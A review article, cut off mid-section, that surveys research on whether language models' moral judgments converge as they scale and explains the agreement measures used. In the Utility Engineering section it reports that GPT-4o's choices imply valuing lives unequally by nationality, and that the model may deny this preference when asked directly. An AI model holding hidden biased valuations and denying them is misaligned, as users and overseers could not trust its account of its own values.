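# Whether language models' moral judgments converge as models scale

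## Four meanings of convergence and how agreement is measured

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how to split an inheritance, or whether a lie was excusable. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Much of this research bears on whether models' moral judgments converge as the models scale, which roughly means as developers build larger and more capable ones. The results conflict, partly because "convergence" can mean several things.

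### One question, four kinds of convergence

Suppose Nina has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment. That morning an old friend turns up in town for one day, and Nina cancels the drive to spend the day with her. A researcher asks several models whether this was "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", a format that *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used for everyday cases. Suppose also that three small models split two to one, and that their three larger successors all answer "morally wrong". If the researcher then reports that the models converged, this could mean any of four things.

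One meaning is *agreement with people*, or how closely a model's moral judgments match those of a stated human sample. If 80 of 100 people surveyed think that Nina acted wrongly, the larger models now agree with the majority. The sample needs to be stated because it differs a great deal between studies. Machidon and colleagues compared models with the majority view of three annotators per question, from a pool of five. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 47 people recruited online, all born and living in the United States.

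*Agreement between models* is how closely different models' judgments match one another, regardless of what people think. The three larger models would agree just as closely if they had all answered "not wrong" and so disagreed with the 80.

*Consistency* is a property of a single model. A consistent model gives the same verdict (the judgment without the reasons for it) when the same moral question is asked in a different form. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both "Was it wrong of Nina to cancel?" and "Was it acceptable for Nina to cancel?"

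The most demanding of the four is *truth-tracking*: judging as one does because the judgment is correct, so that one would have judged otherwise had it been incorrect. Assume for the sake of the example that Nina did act wrongly, and that she would not have done so if the neighbour had happily released her from the promise the night before. A truth-tracking model changes its verdict when the researcher adds that detail. A model that answers "wrong" whenever "promised" and "cancelled" occur in the same story gets the original case right and the altered one wrong. (Passing this test would be weak evidence, since a model that merely reproduced what most people would say would pass it too.)

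Each of these can hold without the others, except when agreement with people is perfect. Imagine ten questions with a clear human majority on each. Model A departs from the majority on questions 1 and 2, and model B on questions 3 and 4. Each agrees with people on eight questions, but they agree with each other on only six. They would be certain to agree with each other on every question only if both matched the majority on all ten. Two models that answer "not wrong" to everything agree with each other completely and stay consistent under any rewording, however far their answers are from people's or from the truth. Models can also match people and one another on the original wording but be inconsistent, all reversing their judgments when the researcher replaces "wrong" with "acceptable".

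A model can track moral truth without converging in the other senses, because majorities can be mistaken. In a society that approves of slavery, a model that condemned slavery because it is wrong would disagree with the people around it, and perhaps with every other model. It might also be inconsistent, condemning slavery when the question is worded plainly but not when it contains a double negative, and still track the truth within limits.

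Researchers often don't distinguish between matching people's judgments and being right. Most papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues score models against a "ground truth", even though some philosophers argue that reasonable people can differ on moral questions in ways that leave no definitive answer. Machidon and colleagues are more careful. They use the majority verdict as a practical point of comparison and don't claim that it is morally true.

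### What changes when a model scales

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, when the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Over many examples, the network learns patterns that no programmer wrote into it. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and *model size* is the number of parameters a model has. Gemma 27B, one of the models that Machidon and colleagues tested, has about 27 billion, and the smaller Gemma 12B has about 12 billion.

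The first stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, piece by piece. The result is a *base model*, which continues a text in the style of its training texts. Given Nina's story and a question, it may answer the question or write more of the story. In *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model answers, using examples of good replies, people's ratings of alternative replies, or written principles. Both stages can affect the model's moral judgments. The model learns from what people have written about promises and broken promises during pretraining, and the developer can then favour one way of answering moral questions over another during post-training.

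*Reasoning mode* is a setting, applied when the model is used, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. If asked about Nina, a model in this mode might write down what the neighbour stood to lose and whether anyone else could have driven before giving its verdict.

To study the effect of size alone, a researcher would compare models of one family that differ in little else. This is impossible for many leading models because their developers keep the number of parameters secret. Researchers instead use *capability*, meaning performance on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for size. Capability has become a worse stand-in over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in the initial training, whereas gains since January 2025 have come increasingly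 from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. So if this year's model judges Nina differently from last year's, the cause may be its size, its post-training or its reasoning mode, and comparing the two models isn't enough to tell which.

### Why it matters, and three explanations

Some philosophers expect capable reasoners to arrive at moral truths much as they do mathematical ones. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on truths that reason alone can establish. Michael Huemer held in 2016 that people can form moral beliefs as reliably as mathematical ones. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes both views and disputes the inference from agreement to truth. Language models offer a first, imperfect test of this expectation. Their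 capability has grown quickly, and researchers can ask different models the same thousands of questions, but the models learned from human writing, so they are not independent inquirers.

Suppose that the judgments of larger models do turn out to be more alike. Three explanations are on offer:

- Larger models track moral truth better. As their reasoning improves they get more moral questions right, and right answers resemble one another.
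- Larger models are more consistent. They misread fewer questions and apply the same standard from case to case, so there is less random scatter in their verdicts, wherever the standard came from.
- Larger models reproduce their training data and their developers' post-training choices more faithfully. If the texts and the choices are similar, the verdicts will be too.

### Measures of agreement between verdicts

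The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of questions on which two sets of verdicts match. It can compare a model with a human majority, one model with another, or a model's original verdicts with its verdicts on reworded questions. A figure of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which verdicts were compared.

Percentage agreement also comes out high whenever both sides lean the same way. Let two models each answer "wrong" to 80 questions in 100, picking the questions at random. Both will say "wrong" on 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both "not wrong" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68% without having anything in common but the lean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

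$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. If the two models agree on 84 of the 100 questions, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). The same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68 if both models had split their answers evenly, because chance agreement would then be only 50%. This makes it hard to compare kappas from question sets with different mixes of answers. The labels often attached to kappas, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are conventions. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two raters.

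Kappa also doesn't correct for another source of inflation that matters when studying scale, which is that two models can agree more often simply because each has become more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. For two models that are right half the time, the floor is 25%. Moral questions have no undisputed answer key, but the human majority's answers can serve as one in this calculation. In a set of questions where the majority answers "wrong" to half and "not wrong" to the other half, two models that each match the majority 70% of the time, with unrelated departures spread evenly over both answers, agree on 58% of the questions, for a kappa of 0.16. If each matches the majority 90%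 of the time, they agree on 82%, for a kappa of 0.64. The entire increase comes from each model separately moving closer to the human majority.

Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy rates alone. In the example just given, their measure is zero for both pairs. It can also use the probabilities that each model assigns to the answers, so two models that put 49% and 51% on "wrong" no longer count as completely disagreeing.

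Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle any number of raters, missing data, and graded scales on which "slightly wrong" is nearer to "wrong" than to "fine". Suppose two models answer ten questions and differ on two, so $D_o$ is 0.2. If their twenty verdicts are ten "wrong" and ten "not wrong", two verdicts picked at random from that pool differ with probability 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.53, or 0.62. If the models had differed on all ten questions with the same pool of verdicts, alpha would have been −0.9. Values below zero mean more disagreement than chance would produce. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of this literature, describes a study of everyday dilemmas that reports alpha both between models and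 within each model, where it measures a form of self-consistency.

### Profiles and lists of reasons

Some studies compare models' overall value profiles rather than their verdicts on each question. Huang and colleagues built 15,000 questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions, each representing a different one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. The researchers counted how often a model chose the action for each value, which gave a profile of ten numbers, and then calculated the Pearson correlation between profiles. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when two profiles have a perfect increasing linear relationship.

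A correlation does not reflect how strong each model's preferences are. If one model chooses four values in 15, 20, 30 and 35% of cases and another chooses them in 5, 15, 35 and 45%, the correlation is exactly 1, though the second model's preferences are twice as strong.

More importantly for convergence, a correlation of profiles also ignores the individual verdicts. Suppose every question offers an honest, a kind and a fair action, and two models choose these 50, 30 and 20% of the time, independently of each other. Their profiles correlate perfectly, but they choose the same action on only about 38% of the questions. The correlation shows whether two models favour the same values overall, but not whether they would give the same verdict on a particular question.

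Researchers need a measure that compares lists to study the reasons behind verdicts. Machidon and colleagues let annotators and models choose one or more of ten moral principles, among them harm, promise-keeping and respect, whenever they judged an everyday action wrong. A *rationale* is the moral ground that a person or model states for a verdict, and it need not be what caused the verdict. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items across both. Suppose a person condemns Nina on grounds of promise-keeping and harm, and a model condemns her on grounds of promise-keeping and respect. Their verdicts agree completely, but they share only one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Long lists can also lower the overlap: if a model chooses five principles, including both of the person's, the overlap is only 0.4.

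The same researchers also calculate each principle's share of all stated reasons, for people and for models, and average the gaps between the two groups across principles. If people cite harm and promise-keeping equally often and a model cites them 70% and 30% of the time, the average gap is 20 percentage points. This again compares profiles, so the gap can be zero even if people and the model cite harm in different cases.

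## Comparing larger and smaller models with human judgments

Most studies of scale and moral judgment measure how closely models of different sizes match a human sample's answers to the same moral questions. The largest such study found that larger models agree more with people, another found that they agree less, and a third found that the effect of size depends on the question. Earlier work mostly tested whether a model could predict human moral verdicts at all.

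### Early work, 2020 to 2023

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person story and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. For instance, taking a penny off the street is usually fine, but taking the cash from a wallet lying there is not. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain labelled the examples, and the researchers excluded contested cases by discarding examples on which the annotators disagreed. A high score shows that a model can predict verdicts on which nearly all these annotators agreed. The models tested, which have long since been replaced, scored low, though the researchers found the results promising.

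*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdworker judgments of everyday situations, some taken from ETHICS. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that such a model can at best return roughly what a poll of the same crowdworkers would. The objection also applies to much of the later work.

In the best-known result from this period, moral ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, showed the model 16 rated examples, then had it rate 464 short scenarios that people had already rated from very immoral to very moral. They called the result "just one anecdote" and listed exceptions. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

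The figure has held up, but it shows less than it seems to. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios, collected new ratings from Americans on a scale from −4 to +4, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between people and each of four models. But every one of the 30 is plainly good or plainly bad. People's mean ratings lie either between −3.5 and −2.0 or between 2.4 and 3.4, with nothing in the gap. Going by those means, a rule that gave all the good acts one rating and all the bad acts another would also correlate with people at 0.99. So a model can reach this level without any sense of how bad one wrong is compared with another. (The full set of 464 included milder acts, such as yelling at a server, so the crude rule would presumably do worse there.)

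Schröder and colleagues then altered the meaning of each scenario by changing a word or two, so that a good judge had to change the verdict. People rated working to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and working to release *rightfully* convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them 3.86 and 3.81. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. None of the four models was among the leading ones of 2025, so the gap between models and people may well be smaller today.

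The philosophers Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, a researcher still has to ask people to find out whether they would give the same answer.

### How the Moral Machine method works

The most direct studies of the effect of size borrow their questions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should save when it can't avoid an accident. It collected 40 million decisions from participants in 233 countries. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to 52 models, and Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 model configurations. (A configuration is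 one version of a model, with reasoning mode on or off.) The method has four steps:

1. A program generates scenarios with two possible outcomes, Case 1 and Case 2. It varies nine factors at random: species (human or pet), number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether they cross legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve.
2. The model reads each scenario and picks a case. Takemoto used 10,000 scenarios per model, or 5,000 for models in reasoning mode, which are slower.
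3. For each factor, the researcher calculates the *average marginal component effect*: how much more often the model saves characters with one value of the factor than with the other, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. If the model saves the younger group in 75% of cases and the older group in 25%, the effect of age is 0.5. Effects run from −1 to 1.
4. The model now has nine numbers, and so does the human average. The straight-line distance between them is the measure of agreement with people, where $m_k$ is the model's effect for factor $k$ and $h_k$ the human one:

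$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

A distance of 0 means that all nine effects match. The human effects, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto give in round figures, are about 0.6 for saving humans over pets, 0.6 for the larger group, 0.5 for the young, 0.4 for people crossing legally, 0.3 for those of high status, 0.2 for the fit, and 0.1 each for women and for pedestrians. A model that chose at random in every scenario would have effects of zero, which would put it about 1.1 from the human average. A model further away than that must have some systematic preferences that people lack or reverse.

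The distance also doesn't distinguish between opposing people's preferences and exaggerating them. The GPT-4 models that the two researchers tested had effects above 0.9 for both species and number, compared with 0.6 for people. They also favoured women, pedestrians and the law-abiding more strongly than people do, by 0.3 to 0.4, and slightly favoured the less fit (−0.1, compared with 0.2 for people). These six gaps alone give a distance of about 0.78, within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 reported for the family, but only the gap on fitness reverses a human preference.

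### How fast the distance falls

Among the models whose developers publish their size, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from the human average. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model was closer to people than every smaller one. In Meta's Llama family, the models with 70 billion parameters were 0.7 to 0.8 from the human average. The 1-billion-parameter model was at 1.2 and the 3-billion-parameter model, though larger, was farther away at 1.5. Neither of these two did better than flipping a coin.

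With models from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, Takemoto could fit a curve:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Here $S$ is model size. Multiplying the size by ten multiplies the distance by $10^{-0.10}$, or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the distance takes a model $2^{1/0.10} = 2^{10}$ times as large, or about 1,000 times. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and if its magnitude were one standard error larger or smaller, the model would need to be about 550 or 2,200 times as large, respectively.

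The coefficients of Takemoto's simplest statistical model imply a typical distance from human judgments of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. A typical language model with 10 billion parameters is about as far from human judgments as choosing by coin flip would be, although its choices are far from random.

Model size accounts for only half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50). "Scaling law" may be too strong a term for the curve, because a logarithmic curve, on which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by a fixed amount, fits nearly as well (R² = 0.47).

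Reasoning mode also brings models' judgments closer to people's, mainly for small models. Takemoto's coefficients imply that a reasoning model with 1 billion parameters is about 30% closer than a standard model of the same size. The advantage falls to about 20% at 10 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and disappears by 1,000 billion. It shrinks because, in the same analysis, a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance from human judgments by about 24% for standard models but only about 14% for models in reasoning mode.

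Release date, by contrast, had no significant effect once Takemoto had accounted for size (p = 0.76). This may suggest that newer training methods don't bring models closer to people unless the models also grow, although Takemoto notes that 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so a slow trend would be hard to see. Individual updates can still have an effect even if there is no average trend. In the earlier study, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was 0.8 from the human average, while its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1, was 1.6 away. That change is as large as the one the fitted curve predicts for a thousandfold difference in size. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over three versions.

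The trend may not be due to size alone. Takemoto preferred post-trained models because base models often give unreliable answers to such prompts. Each point on the graph therefore reflects both a model's size and its developer's choice of post-training, and developers may well post-train their large models differently from their small ones. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates from the literature. Takemoto grants that isolating the effect of size would require controlled experiments, which are impractical with models this large.

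### Close to people, far from each other

Takemoto also reports that larger models vary less in how far their judgments are from people's. He bases this on looking at the graph and did not run a statistical test. He suggests that larger models may be converging on a shared moral profile, or that each may simply be more consistent and predictable, but he does not choose between these explanations.

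Even a well-established fall in this variance would not show that the models agree with each other. Distance from people is a single number, and two models can be equally far from the human average in different directions. If models A and B are each 0.8 from the human average H, the triangle inequality only sets an upper limit on how far apart they are:

$$d(A,B) \le d(A,H) + d(H,B) = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$$

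A and B can reach this limit. Suppose both match people exactly on eight factors. On the ninth, people have a preference of 0.1 for saving pedestrians over passengers, while A has an effect of 0.9 and B has −0.7. Each is then 0.8 from the human average, but they are 1.6 apart, which is further than a model that chooses at random is from people. Real models have differed by almost this much. According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto, early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an effect of −0.7 on this factor, and a later version had 0.7.

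If the curve holds, increasing model size lowers the limit on how far apart two models' judgments can be. Two models that are each 0.7 from human judgments can be at most 1.4 apart. This is a weak constraint, so measuring agreement between models requires comparing them directly.

### Evidence that larger models move away from people

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. He gave 116 one-sentence vignettes to 21 models from six developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and asked them to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same vignettes for an earlier study. Most of the vignettes describe a violation of one of six "moral foundations" from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority,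 sanctity and liberty. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty, and a girl who takes the car after curfew against her father's orders violates authority.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Kirgis placed the models and the human average on a two-dimensional map, using the two directions in which the ratings varied most. The models clustered by developer, with every OpenAI model after GPT-3.5 grouped to one side. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, in the direction of care, fairness and liberty.

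Kirgis infers this trend from the map and gives no coefficient for it. "Larger" here partly means newer and more capable, and the models also differ in post-training. He calls the findings preliminary because they rest on few questions and responses and on one human sample. One would expect the clustering if each developer's post-training shaped the judgments, but he stresses that his design can't establish the cause.

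Models differ from people on these vignettes even though GPT-3.5 reached a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings on 464 scenarios that included items from the same source. Those scenarios mixed good acts with bad ones, so a model could reach a high correlation just by telling the two apart. Kirgis compared ratings of wrongs only, category by category. A model can rate both disloyalty and cruelty as bad and still rate disloyalty more leniently than people do.

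Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) got a mixed result in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They asked 15 models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements from a psychological questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Five statements concern *impartial beneficence*, such as a duty to give away money one doesn't need, and four concern *instrumental harm*, such as letting innocent people die so that more survive. The researchers averaged each model's ratings over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, because the way a prompt presents the options can affect models' answers.

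On impartial beneficence, the duty to help strangers, larger models scored closer to a sample of 282 lay people, who averaged 3.65. Llama 3 scored 5.49 with 8 billion parameters and 4.01 with 70 billion. The Chinese model Yi scored 5.37 with 6 billion and 4.63 with 34 billion, and GPT-4 scored 3.64. There was no such trend on instrumental harm, which means harming some people to save others. People averaged 3.31, and the small Mistral 7B came closest with 3.22, while its larger relative Mixtral scored 2.11 and GPT-4 scored 2.04. Most of the 15 models differed significantly from people on at least one half of the questionnaire. The researchers' statement that larger models are closer to people therefore holds for impartial beneficence but not for instrumental harm.

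### Clear cases and contested ones

How closely models match people also depends on how much people agree among themselves. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with choices between two patients who need the same kidney, using decisions people had made in earlier experiments. When one patient had the better claim on every count, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In cases the experimenters had designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen.

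Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. In another set of comparisons, people put a patient's age before drinking habits, while many models did the opposite. Models also combined the factors more rigidly. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking, while people sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

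The models also hardly reproduced the disagreement among people. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers did. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) had found the same tendency in GPT-3.5, which gave almost the same answer on repeated runs to questions on which people differ. Dickerson and colleagues answer the objection that a single model needn't vary like a population by arguing that many users consult the same model, so a question that divides people gets the same answer every time.

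The kidney study also includes a small comparison of model sizes, which the researchers ran for another purpose. They measured how often each of four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, predicted the decisions of 132 individual people. They then trained the models further on 3,960 of those people's other decisions.

| Model | Parameters | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 54.3 | 69.3 |
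| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 58.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 56.1 | 72.1 |

Guessing would score about 50%, and a simple statistical model fitted to the same data reached 77.6%, leaving little room for improvement. Before the extra post-training, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 4-billion-parameter one by less than two percentage points. Training on fewer than 4,000 examples added 15 to 19 points. On this task at least, a modest amount of post-training improved agreement with people far more than a nearly sevenfold increase in size.

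### Why the studies disagree

The three main comparisons differ in almost every choice that a researcher has to make.

| Study | What models judge | Human baseline | Models | Larger models are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto | Whom a driverless car should save | 40 million online decisions, mostly by people in Western countries | 75 configurations, 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters | closer |
| Kirgis | How wrong an act is | Nationally representative US sample | 21, mostly large | further away |
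| Marraffini and colleagues | Statements about utilitarianism | 282 people, 80% with some higher education | 15, from 6 billion parameters up | closer on helping strangers, no clear trend on harm |

The difference in questions could by itself explain the conflicting results. The strongest human preferences in the Moral Machine are for saving humans over pets and many over few, which hardly anyone disputes. A model that learns these preferences gives answers much closer to people's, however it judges loyalty, which the Moral Machine doesn't test. Kirgis's vignettes cover topics on which Americans divide along political lines. According to the theory he uses, liberals give more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives value all the moral foundations more evenly. A model that shifts towards care and fairness therefore moves away from the national average but may move closer to liberal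 Americans, so the same shift could count as growing agreement against a different human baseline.

The choice of models probably matters just as much. Takemoto's smallest model has 0.27 billion parameters, and a model that small may struggle to keep track of nine factors in a paragraph. None of Kirgis's models is known to be nearly that small. Models may first approach the human average as they become able to follow the questions, and the capable ones may then move away from it in a direction that depends on their post-training. This hypothesis would fit both results, and the earlier Moral Machine data partly support it. GPT-4 was 0.6 to 0.8 from the human average, while the newer GPT-4o models were mostly 0.9 to 1.0 from it. In Anthropic's Claude 3 line, the smallest model, Haiku, was closer to the human average than the larger Sonnet and Opus, which were 1.2 from it. Sonnet and Opus favoured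 saving people of low status and poor fitness, which resembles the shift towards care and fairness that Kirgis found.

These are only a handful of models, and Takemoto's single curve for the whole range can't show whether the trend flattens or reverses for the largest models. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models all three sets of questions and compare sizes within model families that share the same post-training. Machidon and colleagues came closer to this by comparing two sizes of Gemma.

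### Why the human average is not a moral standard

Takemoto describes his results as the scaling of "moral judgment capabilities", which suggests that a model closer to people judges better. He also says that the human average he uses is not a universal moral standard. That caveat deserves more weight than the description, because an average depends on whom researchers ask and when. Harding and colleagues point to American attitudes on LGBT issues, which shifted quickly in the 2000s. A model that matched the average before the shift would not have matched it afterward, even if the model's judgments had stayed the same. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) goes further and argues that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. On this view, researchers should talk about values instead, and say whose values they are measuring.

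The Moral Machine average includes preferences that many ethicists reject. People save the higher-status group about 65% of the time (an effect of 0.3) and the fitter group about 60% of the time (an effect of 0.2). Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto discuss, calls instead for equal treatment regardless of demographic characteristics.

Suppose that a model follows this rule. It gives no weight to age, gender, fitness or status, and it matches people exactly on the other five factors. Using the rounded human effects, its distance from the human average is

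$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.62$$

Of the 52 models in the earlier study, a version of GPT-4 was closest to human judgments, at a distance of 0.6. A model that treated everyone equally would therefore score slightly worse than GPT-4, and could improve its score only by favoring some people's lives over others'.

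## Comparing models from different developers

Researchers who compare models with each other have found anything from near-identical value profiles to near-chance agreement on contested cases, depending on what they compare. Only one of the studies below ordered its models by capability.

### Whether models have stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that models converge as they become more capable. They compiled 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked models which of two events they would prefer. The main text gives the number of models as 23, but the appendix lists 33, all post-trained to chat.

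A model had to answer "A" or "B". Models don't always repeat their answers, and some favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked a model most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options. This gave them a probability for each pair, so a model might prefer a horse to a kayak in 80% of its answers. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so a program started with a random selection and then mostly added pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

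The researchers then looked for a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number such that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Real answers never fit perfectly. Each outcome $x$ therefore gets a mean utility $m_x$ and a variance $s_x^2$, which reflects how much the model wavers about it. The predicted probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

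$\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If the horse has a mean utility of 1.5 and the kayak 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the predicted probability of choosing the horse is 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible. The researchers then tested the predictions on further comparisons.

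The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also contradicted themselves less. One such contradiction is a *preference cycle*, in which a model prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to $10, and $10 to the horse. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

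Two other tests supported the same conclusion. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

These findings all concern consistency, and a model can be consistent without having sensible values. If a model ranked the 500 outcomes alphabetically, its preferences would contain no cycles and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Larger models may also have firmer preferences partly because they attend to both options. Less capable models more often pick "A" (or "B") whatever the options are. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because utility functions fit much better when they average a model's choices over both orders of the options.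 But averaging would cancel a meaningless bias towards one letter just as well.

### What utility convergence measures

Once each model has a list of 500 utilities, comparing two models means comparing two lists. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the two models' utilities for outcome $i$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

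Cosine similarity equals 1 when one list of utilities is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the lists are unrelated. If both lists average zero, it is the same as the Pearson correlation. Similarity rose substantially with MMLU scores, including between models from different developers. The researchers also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score, and the spread of utilities within these groups shrank as scores rose. They call this *utility convergence*.

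They hypothesize that large models' utilities are more alike because the models learn from overlapping pretraining data, but the experiment can't test this. Every model on their list had also been through post-training, so developers' similar choices at that stage could equally have made the utilities more alike. A later section covers the evidence on both possible causes.

A less interesting explanation is also possible, which is that larger models simply answer with less noise. Random noise in two lists lowers the correlation between them, by roughly

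$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{q_A \, q_B}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of the variation in each model's list that would come out the same if a researcher measured it again. Suppose that the underlying preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8, whatever their size. If only half the variation in small models' utilities is stable, two small models will appear to correlate at 0.4. If 90% is stable in large models, two of those will appear to correlate at 0.72. The measured similarity nearly doubles, although nobody's values have moved any closer together. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rises in the same models, some of the convergence probably has this source. They did check that utilities stay stable when the question changes in language, spelling or phrasing, but the checks they report cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The smallest models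 on their list, where noise would matter most, have 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The outcomes themselves are a bigger problem for studying moral judgment. The paper prints 20 examples. Twelve are things that "you" receive, do or become, including a horse, a cloud storage account, and a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. Of the other eight, a few have obvious moral content, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, but one is an athlete setting a world record. Two models that both prefer $500,000 to $10 will have more similar utilities, but that isn't evidence of whether they would agree that Nina should have kept her promise. The question is also about what the model would *prefer*, not what is right.

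Some of the study's other experiments are more closely related to morality. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and found that most models clustered together politically. They report this as a fact about current models, not a trend with scale. They also calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they say the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

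### Near-perfect correlations between value profiles

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between what models say they value and what they choose. They also found the closest agreement between models in this literature. They tested five American and five Chinese models on their 15,000 multiple-choice questions from Reddit, and the correlation between any two models' profiles of ten values was between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with a range of −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of people.

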